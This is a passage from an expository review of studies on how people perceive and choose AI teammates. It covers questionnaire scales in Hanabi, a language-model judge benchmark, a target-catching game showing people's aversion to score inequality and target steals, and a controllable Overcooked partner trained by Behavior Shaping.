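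The researchers tried the scales on 94 students playing Hanabi, 182 people checking facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 Tesla drivers who used the car's trip planner. The drivers answered only the first scale, because a trip planner isn't really a teammate.

The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. After they dropped a fifteenth item that fitted badly, the cooperativity items mostly formed a single group. The scale's reliability was excellent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, and values near 1 mean that the answers rise and fall together.

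The teaming items fitted three groups better than one, but in Hanabi the groups differed slightly from the ones the researchers had planned. Two statements about putting one's own goals aside for the partner tended to form a separate group. The planned groups did as well or better in the chatbot study, so the researchers kept them. Internal consistency (alpha) averaged 0.91 for the team items, 0.77 for the partner items, and 0.55 for the self items.

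The Hanabi students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. Attig and colleagues expected the students to rate the partners in that order.

| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
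| Teaming: partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students' ratings clearly separated the learned agent from the other two partners on both scales. The gap between the human and the rule-based agent was small on the cooperativity scale and not statistically significant on the teaming scale as a whole. On predictability alone, the students rated both the human and the rule-based agent at 3.7 and the learned agent at 2.3.

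The students learned whether each partner was human after playing but before rating it, so some of the gap between human and agent may reflect what they think of machines. Rainbow had also trained only with a rule-based agent, so students may have rated it low because it played badly with people. Attig and colleagues leave comparing ratings with performance to future studies. Until then, we know that the scales can distinguish a poor partner from a good one, but not whether they can distinguish partners with equal scores.

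In Hanabi, ratings of cooperativity correlated more strongly with perceived competence (an average of 0.74) than with warmth (0.57). In Coins, competence was no advantage. The difference makes sense because a skilled partner helps you in Hanabi, but not in Coins if that partner is selfish. Researchers therefore can't assume that competence or warmth will matter as much in one task as it did in another.

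The self items are the closest these scales come to measuring whether people felt useful, and the answers barely changed with the partner. Students agreed that they had contributed whether they played with a person or with the unpopular learned agent. Attig and colleagues suspect that people like to see themselves as cooperative, though Hanabi also forces everyone to take part. The wording may be another reason, since a student who gave good hints to a partner that wasted them could truthfully report contributing but may still have felt useless.

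### A language model as the judge

Questionnaires need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive to run. *CollabBench* (2026) replaces the participants with simulated players and a language-model judge. The agent under test works with a simulated player in either a version of Overcooked with messages or a household game in which the pair search for objects and put them in the right place. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the human part, following one of many profiles derived from personality traits. One type of player is anxious and keeps asking for confirmation, while another works alone and rarely communicates.

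DeepSeek-V3.1 also serves as the judge. It reads the game in windows of three steps and scores the agent's helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy, starting each at 5 and deducting 1 to 3 points per fault. The final score for each quality is

5 − 0.8 × (faults per window) − 0.8 × (most points lost in any window) − penalty for silence

Suppose an agent commits five faults in ten windows and loses 2 points in the worst one. Its score is 5 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 3.0. If it never sends a message, it loses another 2 points and scores 1.0. This penalty starts when messages make up less than 15% of its steps, whether or not the player wants to talk. The judge also grades the agent's private reasoning, which a human partner wouldn't normally see.

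The benchmark's developers compared several model judges with human raters, using games with five types of simulated player in five household tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.75 for helpfulness, 0.77 for trustfulness and 0.74 for empathy. GPT-5.2's were 0.65, 0.83 and 0.87. Smaller models did worse, and one with 14 billion parameters reached only 0.28 for helpfulness. The stronger judges agreed fairly well with the human raters, but the developers don't report how many raters there were. Because the players were simulated, the raters could judge whether an agent looked helpful but had no experience of working with it.

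A small user study comes closer to that. Fifteen people played the household game with three versions of a language model: the original, one trained only to finish quickly, and one trained also to please a language-model judge. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the original. People rated the version trained to please the judge highest on all three qualities, and described the one trained only for speed as efficient but cold. So in this case, training on a judge's opinion did produce a partner that people liked better, but fifteen participants are few and some of the questions were muddled. One item asked whether the agent's actions fitted the shared goals, whether it understood the plan and whether its actions made sense, so anyone who agreed with only part of it had no good option.

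Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated how well 900 AI assistant responses supported the user's agency, which is related to the wish for role autonomy. The judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' average rating more closely than a typical worker agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *CLARA* (2026), a dashboard that scores collaboration from 0 to 100, the language model's scores differed from the human experts' average by 8.8 points, while individual experts differed from one another by 10.3. On contribution, however, the model's difference was larger than the experts' (9.0 points against 7.2).

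These comparisons overstate how well the models do, since an average is easier to match than any one person's opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that, for text about computer code, combining the ratings of people who disagree into a single label often makes a language-model judge look as good as a human rater or better. The problem is worse for partner preferences, where a designer may need to know how people disagree. For example, if half of a team wants frequent messages and the other half wants none, a judge that matches the average is wrong about every member.

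In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) use judges much more narrowly, only to label messages, for instance as complying with a teammate or challenging them. Program code checks the outcome. Two people labeled 20 messages each and agreed with the judges on 33 of the 40. That is encouraging, although with so few messages the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. But the teammates in this benchmark are scripts and other language models, and the tests reward conduct that researchers who study human teams consider good, so an agent could pass every test and still not be a partner people would choose.

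### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What it captures best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | how demanding the work was | fairness, role autonomy, feeling useful |
| Fluency items | smooth timing, who carried the team | role autonomy |
| Warmth and competence | the partner's apparent intentions and skill | how the pair shared the work |
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | predictability, openness to influence | role autonomy, feeling useful |
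| Teaming Perception Scale | the sense of being a team | role autonomy, and feeling useful except in part |
| *CollabBench* judge | visible help and support | the person's own experience |
| Partner choice | whether people want the partner at all | the reasons |

None of the questionnaires measures role autonomy directly. The cooperativity scale includes a statement that the person could influence how the agent proceeded, but influencing a partner is different from choosing one's own role. For example, a cook might be able to send the agent for onions but never get to serve a soup. Researchers could add a statement such as "I could choose which part of the work to do". For feeling useful, "We would have done worse without me" would be a more direct measure than asking whether the person contributed.

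People judge a partner against the one they have just had, so a mediocre agent looks better after a terrible one. In the first two studies, McKee and colleagues shuffled the order of agents for each participant to keep this effect from favoring any one agent. In Study 3, each person met only one agent, with no earlier partner for comparison.

Novelty is harder to deal with, because a new partner may be interesting at first and irritating a week later, or the reverse. In Study 1, people rated the same agent fairly consistently across three games, but they played all three within about 20 minutes. The studies by Attig and colleagues were also short. Some researchers who study fairness in human-robot teams ask for ratings repeatedly during a task. This can show whether opinions change, but only if the experiment lasts long enough.

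In Study 3, participants rated their partner's warmth immediately before deciding whether to keep that partner, which may have led them to give warmth more weight than they otherwise would. An experimenter could check this by having a random half of the participants decide first and give their ratings afterwards.

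## A target-catching game in which the strongest partner was chosen least

Mayer and colleagues built a game in which a person and an AI partner work toward a team score but can also see how many points each has caught. People least wanted to play with the AI partner that scored the most, choosing it in only about one comparison in five. A slightly altered version that avoided whatever the person was chasing did about as well for the team, and people chose it almost two-thirds of the time.

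### Five targets or fifteen

The game takes place inside a circle on a computer screen. Targets enter at the edge, cross in a straight line and leave. Each is worth between 0 and 15 points, and low-value targets are more common than high-value ones. When a player clicks on a target, the program steers the player's square along the best path to intercept it, so the player only has to choose a target. A marker shows which target each player is chasing, and a panel shows the team score, the person's score and the AI's score.

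When a player catches a target, the program keeps tracking its path invisibly and sends in a replacement only when the target would have left the circle. Catching targets faster therefore doesn't make new ones appear sooner, and every target the AI takes is one the person can't have. With up to 15 targets in the circle, there are usually enough for both players, but with up to 5, they often want the same one.

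The researchers recruited 300 people online and analyzed data from the 287 who gave complete answers. Each person played two three-minute rounds with each of two agents, drawn from a set of five. One pair of rounds had up to 5 targets and the other had up to 15, and the order varied. The agents changed color between the pairs, so people had reason to think they were meeting new partners. After each pair, participants rated both agents on eight statements, chose the one they preferred and explained why. Everyone received $5 regardless of score.

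### One planner, five partners

All five agents use the same planner. It checks every sequence of up to three targets, calculates where the agent would catch each one, and adds up the points. Later catches count for less because new targets may have changed the best plan by then. The planner multiplies the value of a later catch by 0.9 for each new target expected in the meantime. A 10-point target counts as 8.1 points if two new ones are likely to appear before the agent sets out for it.

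The agent follows the best sequence and switches only if another would earn at least 20% more points. In Mayer and colleagues' pilot tests, people saw an agent with a lower threshold as erratic and one with a higher threshold as rigid. So even the least considerate of the five agents was fairly easy to follow.

That agent, called Ignorant, is the unchanged planner. It has no information about which target the person has clicked on, so it may well go for the same one. Omit has this information, and it excludes from its plans the person's target and any others the person will pick up on the way. If the person clicks on something else, the old target becomes available to Omit again.

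The other three agents are Omit with one further change:

- Divide only considers targets it can catch in the half of the circle away from the person. The dividing line moves as the person moves.
- Delay pauses after each catch before it picks a new target. The pause matches the person's own speed, using a running average of their last five pauses.
- Bottom-Feeder reverses the values and goes for the cheapest targets, which leaves the valuable ones to the person.

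### Who scored and whom people chose

Ignorant scored more points than any other agent at both densities, and people scored the fewest points when paired with it. With 5 targets, people scored the most with Delay, followed by Divide, and they did better with any of the four considerate agents than with Ignorant. With 15 targets, they scored the most with Bottom-Feeder, but their scores depended less on the partner.

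Omit's lower score and the person's higher one almost cancelled out in the team score. With 5 targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest and teams with Omit were close behind. With 15 targets, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

The table shows how often people chose each agent, first over Ignorant and then over all the agents they compared it with.

| Agent | Over Ignorant, 5 targets | Overall, 5 targets | Over Ignorant, 15 targets | Overall, 15 targets |
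|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | 82% | 65% | 71% | 62% |
| Divide | 76% | 49% | 86% | 68% |
| Delay | 79% | 50% | 79% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 82% | 67% | 71% | 44% |
| Ignorant | – | 20% | – | 23% |

If the researchers spread people evenly over the ten possible pairs, about 29 people compared each pair of agents, so a single head-to-head figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The overall figures are more reliable because each is based on about 115 people.

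With 15 targets, the partners Omit and Ignorant produced practically the same team score, and 71% of the people who played with both chose Omit. This supports the claim that people prefer some partners to others when the scores are equal.

With 5 targets, people even seem to have chosen partners with lower team scores. Teams scored slightly lower with Omit than with Ignorant, and lower still with Bottom-Feeder, yet 82% preferred Omit to Ignorant and 82% preferred Bottom-Feeder to Ignorant. But these scores are averages, and each person played only one short round with each agent at that density, so some may by luck have scored higher with the agent that was weaker on average. To establish that people gave up points, we would need to know how many chose the partner with the lower team score in their own two rounds.

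Neither density shows that consideration raises the team score. People scored more with Omit than with Ignorant, but Omit scored less itself.

### What predicted the choices

Mayer and colleagues fitted the pairwise choice model twice, once with measurements from the game and once with people's ratings. The measurements were the two players' scores, the score inequality, how often the players' paths crossed, and the number of steals, in which the AI catches a target the person had marked first.

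The researchers report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. Here a Bayes factor is the amount by which the data should multiply the odds that a measurement belongs in the model. A factor above 10 is strong evidence for including the measurement, one below 1/10 is strong evidence against including it, and one between 1/3 and 3 is largely inconclusive.

| Measurement | Bayes factor, 5 targets | Bayes factor, 15 targets |
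|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AI's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Score inequality | 7.1 | 272 |
| Steals by the AI | 8,102 | 2.5 |
| Crossing paths | 1.0 | 0.6 |

People tended to reject the partner with the larger score inequality at both densities. They also tended to reject the one that stole more, but the evidence for this is convincing only with 5 targets.

Neither player's score had a notable effect, but the researchers' conclusion that performance didn't drive people's preferences is too strong, because Bayes factors close to 1 are not evidence that an effect is absent. The scores are also hard to separate from the inequality, because whenever the AI is ahead, the inequality is the AI's score minus the person's. In those rounds, someone who dislikes inequality will make the same choices as someone who wants more points for themselves and fewer for the AI. Only rounds in which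 the person is ahead can help tell the two apart.

Using the game measurements, the model correctly predicted 62% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the measurements may do little more than identify Ignorant, which appears in four of the ten possible pairs and which people rejected almost four times out of five. Always predicting that people would reject Ignorant, and guessing at random when it wasn't in the pair, would have been right about 62% of the time with 5 targets and 61% with 15. Always predicting the more popular agent in a pair would have been right about 70% of the time, although this figure is slightly inflated because the same choices determine which agent counts as more popular. People were therefore probably reacting to something about the agents that the five measurements missed.

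The ratings predicted 84% of choices with 5 targets and 81% with 15. These high figures aren't surprising, because someone who has just rated one partner as more fun than the other will usually choose that partner. We therefore learn more from the ratings about what the preference feels like than about what causes it. Fun was the strongest predictor with 15 targets. With 5, the strongest were whether the bot and the person "were a team" and whether they had a similar playing style. Competence had no clear effect with either number of targets after accounting for the other ratings.

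### Inequity aversion

Mayer and colleagues attribute the effect of score inequality to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Economists introduced the idea to explain why people sometimes turn down money. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, even though a purely selfish player would accept any offer.

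Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, account for this by subtracting a penalty for inequality from a player's payoff. With two players, the utility of a player who receives x while the other receives y is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α is how much the player minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Suppose a player with α = 0.5 is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting would leave them $6 behind, for a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting gives a utility of 0, so they reject. They would accept any offer above $2.50.

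Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, since people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with β = 1 who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar, which seems implausible. They set no upper limit on α. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β.

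In the target game, people also seemed to mind outscoring the AI less than being outscored by it. However, this comes from a graph of average scores and choices for the five agents. The regression uses the absolute difference between the scores, so it assigns the same effect to a lead and a shortfall of the same size. Replacing that difference with separate measures of the person's lead and shortfall would test the asymmetry directly.

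The formula also needs adapting. In the original, x and y are sums of money that the players keep, but here the person received $5 regardless and the AI received nothing. In terms of money, the choice between Ignorant and Omit made no difference to inequality at all. The model can only apply if people treat the points on the screen as payoffs. If they care about the team score as well as the gap, and h and a are the person's and the AI's points, one way to write this is

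U = (h + a) − α × max(a − h, 0) − β × max(h − a, 0)

As an invented example, suppose a person scores 100 points while Ignorant scores 200, but scores 130 with Omit, which scores 165. The team scores 5 points fewer with Omit, but the gap shrinks from 100 to 35. With α at the average of 0.467, the person's utility is about 253 with Ignorant and 279 with Omit, so an ordinary dislike of being behind would easily outweigh a small loss of points. Under this version, people would still welcome each extra point from an AI that is already ahead, unless their α was above 1.

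People may not mind a machine's points as they would mind another person's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an online experiment with 1,198 people that varied what happened to a machine's payoff. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that people were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when a human received its earnings as when they weren't told who did. In the target game, nobody received the AI's points. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people paid for their individual output did not envy robots working alongside them. If the same is true in the target game, envy doesn't explain people's dislike of large gaps.

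Fehr and Schmidt treated an equal split as fair because their players entered the laboratory as equals and got their roles at random. A person and a program that checks every three-target sequence don't start out as equals, so people may not expect equal scores.

### Inequality, usefulness or interference?

Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully, but the evidence for this is indirect. The closest rating, "I contributed more to the team's performance", had no clear effect on people's choices at either density. It also measures people's share of the contribution, which isn't the same as feeling useful.

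A better measure would be how many points the team would lose without the person. Because the arrival of targets doesn't depend on how anyone plays, the researchers could replay a round's targets with the AI alone and subtract its score from the team's. With 5 targets, Ignorant would probably catch many of the targets the person had caught, so the person would add little to the total. If people's choices followed this difference more closely than the score inequality, that would be good evidence that they want to be useful.

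The two wishes may also affect each other. In *Social preferences shaped by conflicting motives* (2012), people were more satisfied with someone else getting the better outcome if they had helped create the outcomes, even with only a little influence. A person who feels useful may therefore not mind being well behind the AI.

Annoyance at interference has better support, at least with 5 targets, where steals had a clear effect in a model that also included both scores and the inequality. A steal wastes the person's time because they were moving toward a target that is now gone and have to pick another. It can also look hostile. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In his theory, an unequal result bothers people more if they think the other player meant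 it. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter but leave them out of the formula to keep it simple.

Ignorant had no information about what the person was chasing, so it couldn't steal targets deliberately. But the person saw only its marker landing on their target. One participant wrote that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate". People don't seem to have rejected Ignorant for being unpredictable, since they said they understood its intentions about as well as those of the other agents.

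These explanations are hard to separate with only five agents. Ignorant stole the most, had the highest score of any agent, and left the person with their lowest score. The other four all avoid the person's targets. It would help to add a fast agent that never steals but finishes far ahead of the person, and a slow one that often steals but finishes level. If people preferred the slow one, inequality would be the more likely explanation, and if they preferred the fast one, interference would be.

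### Slowing an agent down

People dislike falling behind an AI, but slowing it down with pauses made it less popular. Delay differs from Omit only in these pauses. Of the people who played with both, only 23% chose Delay when there were 5 targets, and 35% when there were 15.

With 5 targets, people scored more with Delay than with any other agent, and Delay paused to keep the AI from pulling ahead. Someone who cared only about their own score, or only about keeping it close to the AI's, should usually have preferred Delay to Omit, but about three-quarters of people preferred Omit. Although the group was small, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality alone determines which partner people prefer.

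Delay's overall figures of 50% and 54% also overstate its popularity, because one of its four rivals was Ignorant. Against the three considerate agents, people chose Delay on average 39% of the time with 5 targets and 45% with 15. They chose it over Ignorant 79% of the time, but that may have been only because Delay, besides being slow, leaves the person's targets alone. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no agent that was slow but otherwise like Ignorant.

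The pauses may have looked like a lack of effort. They may also have made it harder for people to plan, because Delay doesn't pick its next target until it has finished waiting.

Bottom-Feeder holds back in another way, and people's opinion of it depended on the number of targets. With 5 targets, it behaves much like Omit, because few are left to choose from once the person's target is off limits, and it was the most popular agent. With 15, it always has a nearly worthless target to chase. People got their own highest scores with it then, but they rated it the least competent of the five agents, and 84% preferred Omit. A person far ahead of such a partner may not mind the lead and may just want a partner that helps, so a penalty for being ahead in this game isn't proof of β.

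Divide became more popular when there were more targets, rising from 49% to 68%. Keeping to one half of the circle is probably only a small handicap when that half contains plenty of targets. When there are only five in the whole circle, the agent has to pass up good ones in the other half that the person can't reach in time either. One participant who liked Divide said it stayed away from where they were playing, so they didn't feel crowded.

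### A bonus for the team score

The paper first appeared in early 2025. The published version, from February 2026, keeps these results and adds a second experiment with 93 people, which Mayer and colleagues designed to address two objections. The first was that flat pay had given people little reason to care about the score, so participants could now earn an extra $2 if their total team score was in the top half for their condition. The second was that rating the agents first might have influenced the choice, a question the Coins study had left open, so each participant now chose once before the ratings and once after.

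Whether people chose an agent before or after filling in the ratings made no meaningful difference to which measurements or ratings predicted their choice. However, people who chose straight after playing leaned toward the second agent, while those who filled in the ratings before choosing leaned toward the first.

With the bonus, people chose Omit 74% of the time, up from 64% in the first experiment, and Divide 42%, down from 59%. Omit's teams had scored nearly as well as Ignorant's or slightly better, so a shift toward Omit makes sense if people were paying more attention to the score. Ignorant rose from 22% to 31%. The researchers found no evidence that this was a real change, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. (The published figures for Delay and Bottom-Feeder in the first experiment, 58% and 49%, don't match the paper's own results by density, which average 52%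 and 56%. It is safer not to read anything into how these two changed.)

However, choosing Ignorant wouldn't have earned anyone a larger bonus. The bonus depended on rounds with partners the researchers had assigned, and people played with the same two agents whichever they said they preferred. We therefore don't know how many would still have picked Omit with 5 targets if doing so had reduced their pay. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, has since modeled when people switch an AI's advice off and when they switch it back on, a decision that does have consequences.

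The display may also have made inequality matter more. Players could see their own score next to the AI's throughout the round, which encourages comparison. Overcooked and Hanabi have only a shared score, so a player might notice that the work was divided unevenly without knowing by how much. Hiding the individual scores from half of the participants would show how much the display contributes.

Participants spent only six minutes with each agent, and for half of that time the agent had a different color. They may not have had time to learn how to work around Ignorant, or to get bored with Omit.

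All five agents also follow rules that the researchers wrote. This makes it clear what each agent does differently, but Omit's rule relies on information that most partners don't have. When the person clicks on a target, Omit receives that click. A robot at a workbench has to guess from someone's movements which part they are reaching for. If it guesses wrong, it may take the part they wanted or stay away from a job that nobody is doing.

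## Overcooked with a partner the player can control

McDonald and Gonzalez built an Overcooked partner whose job the player can set directly, so the partner doesn't have to guess what the player wants. A player can, for example, have it fill the pots and leave the deliveries alone. Players found the partner more enjoyable and more effective when they chose its settings themselves, even when the score was the same. It is much less clear whether they would accept a lower score to have the partner behave as they like.

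### One agent with many ways of cooking

The training method, Behavior Shaping, is a modified form of self-play. Besides the kitchen, the agent sees three numbers, or weights, which determine how much extra reward it gets for doing particular jobs itself. Its reward for a round is

reward = team's deliveries + w₁ × own deliveries + w₂ × own onions put in pots + w₃ × own soups plated

Each delivery by the team counts as 1 point. The agent gains reward for doing a job with a positive weight and loses reward for doing one with a negative weight.

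Before each training round, the program draws new weights for both cooks from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The same policy controls both cooks, but each acts only on its own weights. Over 500 million steps of play, the agent learns to behave under any combination of weights. It also gets used to partners who neglect one job or insist on another, because its partner's weights change each round.

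After training, a person can set the weights by hand. Players see two controls, "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot", and can set each to Discourage (−1), Neutral (0) or Encourage (1). The delivery control sets the weights for both plating and delivering.

The player's settings are incentives, so the agent may still do something the player discourages. Suppose a player encourages onions and discourages deliveries. The agent earns 3 points for filling a pot with three onions and 1 more when somebody delivers the soup. If it plates and delivers the soup itself, it also loses 2 points, a net loss of 1, so it does better when the player takes over. But a full pot has no room for more onions, so if the player never comes for the soup, the agent can still gain by delivering it and refilling the pot.

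Any-Play, the Hanabi agent, learns to adapt to partners with different styles, whereas McDonald and Gonzalez keep the agent that can change its own style. They chose the three behaviors in advance so that players would understand the controls. As a result, players can't ask for anything else, such as a partner that stays out of their way.

### The agent without its controls

The researchers first tested whether the agent played well with people. They set its weights to zero, gave players no controls and compared it with an ordinary self-play agent. Each of 59 people recruited online played two 45-second rounds in the same kitchen, one with each agent, and said which agent they preferred. Each participant did this twice in each of five kitchens.

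In four of the kitchens, teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes, and most people preferred it. With the weights at zero, both agents have the same goal, so the advantage presumably comes from the variety in training. The researchers tuned the training parameters for the self-play agent and reused them for the Behavior Shaping agent, so better tuning doesn't explain the difference. But ordinary self-play is an easy baseline to beat with human partners, as Carroll and colleagues showed with their "headstrong" agents.

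The exception was Forced Coordination, where a counter divides the kitchen. The cook on the left passes onions and plates across, and the cook on the right does the potting, plating and delivering. The player was always on the left. The three weights affect only the jobs on the right, so varying them in training did not expose the agent to different ways of passing supplies. A weight for putting items on the counter would have been more useful there.

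McDonald and Gonzalez add that the left-hand cook may have learned its job badly, because the settings sometimes discouraged the right-hand cook from making soup. But a person did the left-hand job in the experiment, so poor training on that side could have affected the agent only by giving it a worse partner to practice with.

People's preferences followed the score in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether they wanted anything else from a partner.

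### Seeing the settings and choosing them

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the Behavior Shaping agent and earned a bonus for each dish. All three versions used the same policy:

- With the controllable partner, players chose the settings before each round, and these stayed on the screen.
- With the fixed partner, players saw settings that the program had picked at random, but couldn't change them.
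- With the hidden partner, the program also picked the settings at random, but players didn't see them.

The random settings never discouraged both jobs, because such a partner would have had little reason to cook. Each person played in two of the five kitchens, with three rounds per partner in each kitchen. They then chose one of the partners for a tenth round.

After each round, players used a slider, which the researchers divided into 21 steps, to show how far they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with. The effects below are in slider steps and come from a regression that adjusts for the kitchen and the settings. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

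| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of hidden | 1.76 | 0.39* | 0.18* |
| Controllable instead of hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The fixed partner differs from the hidden one only in that players can see its settings. Seeing the settings accounts for most of the gain in predictability, 1.76 of the 2.09 steps. The remaining difference in predictability was 0.01 when the researchers compared only the partners with visible settings and adjusted for how well players thought each partner had followed its settings.

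Seeing the settings added little to the other two ratings, which were how effective and how enjoyable players found the partner. Choosing the settings added another 1.16 steps of effectiveness and 1.21 of enjoyment. An extra dish raised enjoyment by about as much as being able to choose, but this only compares ratings. Nobody had to give up a dish to get the controls, so it doesn't show whether players would make that trade.

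Players may enjoy having controls because they get a partner that suits them. Someone who likes serving, for example, can encourage the partner to handle onions and discourage it from making deliveries. The regression adjusts for how people in general rate each combination of settings, but not for how well it suits a particular player. To separate the effect of control from that of a good match, an experimenter could ask players which settings they would like, then later give some of them those settings and describe them as random. If players enjoyed that partner as much as one they had set themselves, a good match would be enough, and an agent that learned people's wishes by watching them could work without controls.

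When players picked a partner for the last round, the controllable one was the most popular. The researchers' model, which accounts for the scores a player had reached with each partner, predicts that a majority would choose it in every kitchen. But players could give the controllable partner any settings the others might have, so someone who cared only about the bonus would also have had good reason to choose it. Its popularity therefore isn't evidence that players accepted fewer dishes in exchange for control.

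### Did players give up dishes for a partner with one job?

The settings players chose for the last round are better evidence of a sacrifice. McDonald and Gonzalez reasoned that a partner with one clear job is easier to predict, so players who value predictability should encourage one job and discourage the other. Players who care only about the score should choose whichever settings raise it most.

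| Kitchen | Settings that players favored | How these compared on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | one job encouraged, the other discouraged | other settings did as well or better |
| Coordination Ring | one job encouraged, the other discouraged | other settings did as well or better |
| Asymmetric Advantages | one job encouraged, the other discouraged | other settings did as well or better |
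| Counter Circuit | split between onions only and both jobs encouraged | both were below the best |
| Forced Coordination | both jobs encouraged | the agent has to do both jobs there |

Three of the kitchens fit the prediction. Counter Circuit fits only partly, because many players there encouraged both jobs and scored below the best settings without getting a partner with one clear job. Forced Coordination provides little evidence for or against it, because discouraging either job would stop the team from making soup.

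Even in those three kitchens, players gave up dishes only where another setting scored higher than the one they chose, not where the two tied. They also had little chance to find out which settings scored best. By the last round in a kitchen, a player had tried at most three of the nine possible combinations (two controls with three positions each) with the controllable partner and seen one more with the fixed partner. Only the researchers could compare average scores across many players. Someone who gave the agent one job may have believed that this would produce the most soup, which is a sensible guess in Asymmetric Advantages, where one cook is closer to the onions and the other to the serving counter.

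Control over the partner can give players role autonomy as well as predictability. A player who sets the agent to fill pots, for example, keeps the deliveries for themselves.

People may like to deliver dishes. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds in Cramped Room with a self-play agent they couldn't control. Among the 23 people whose data the researchers kept, players made a growing share of the deliveries over the rounds, while the team score didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that people would rather deliver dishes than put onions in the pot. However, the study was small and served as a demonstration of new software for such experiments. Players could also have thought that the bonus of 3 cents per dish depended on who delivered it, or the agent may have handled the onions so quickly that delivering was the only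 job left.

In Counter Circuit, the one-job partner that players favored was the one that fills pots. This is consistent with players wanting to deliver themselves, because players who cared only about predictability should be equally happy with a partner that only delivers. However, the layout may have made it convenient for the partner to fill pots while the player delivered.

Checking whether players rated partners with one job as more predictable would test the researchers' explanation more directly. An experimenter could also show players the average score for each combination before they chose, to find out whether they would knowingly give up dishes.

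### When the partner ignores its settings

When players could see the partner's settings, they also rated how well it had followed them. The higher they rated this, the more predictable, effective and enjoyable they found the partner. For two of these ratings, the relationship was stronger when players had chosen the settings themselves. The table shows how much each rating rose for each additional step on the "followed its settings" slider.

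| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Controllable partner | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If a player rates a partner five steps lower for following the settings, the model predicts that effectiveness drops by about 2.8 steps for a fixed partner and 3.7 for a controllable one. When both partners get an average rating for following the settings, the controllable one is ahead by 0.94 steps on effectiveness and 0.83 on enjoyment. Both advantages disappear if players rate both partners a little over five steps below that average.

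Disobedience reduced predictability by about the same amount for both partners, so surprise doesn't explain the larger penalty. A more likely reason is that players who choose the settings plan their own work around them. Someone who has told the agent to fill pots may go for a plate and find the agent already holding one. Players with a fixed partner have to adapt to whatever the program picked, so they may be less invested in the plan. Players may also take it more personally when the partner ignores their own choice than when it ignores a random one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

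The evidence for the penalty is also weaker than it appears, because players gave all four ratings at the same time. Someone annoyed by a bad round may mark the partner down on everything, including whether it followed its settings. Counting how often the agent did a job the player had discouraged would avoid this problem.

Some disobedience results from how the agent learns. An agent discouraged from delivering soup may still gain by delivering one that is blocking a pot, which may also help the team. A designer could forbid discouraged jobs outright, but then the soup would keep blocking the pot whenever the player was busy.

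### Control while the work is going on

Players in these experiments chose the settings before a round and couldn't change them until the next one. That takes little effort, but it doesn't help when the situation changes halfway through. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) give users more thorough control in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They argue that learned Overcooked partners tend to work independently of the human, and they let users read a partner's rules and reprogram it.

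According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), people who work with coding agents also consistently want control over when and how the agent acts throughout a task. The paper proposes that agents recognize important decisions and let the user redirect them at those points, while handling small steps on their own.

But directing a partner during the work takes attention. The alternative is a partner that decides for itself when to act and when to ask. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) tested such a partner in a computer game where a person and a robot sort deliveries of books and documents in an office. Only the person can pick up documents, and only the robot can pick up their labels. The team earns 5 points for each book or completed folder and 1 for each piece of trash.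 Either partner can answer the doorbell to accept a delivery, but the person can't always see it ringing.

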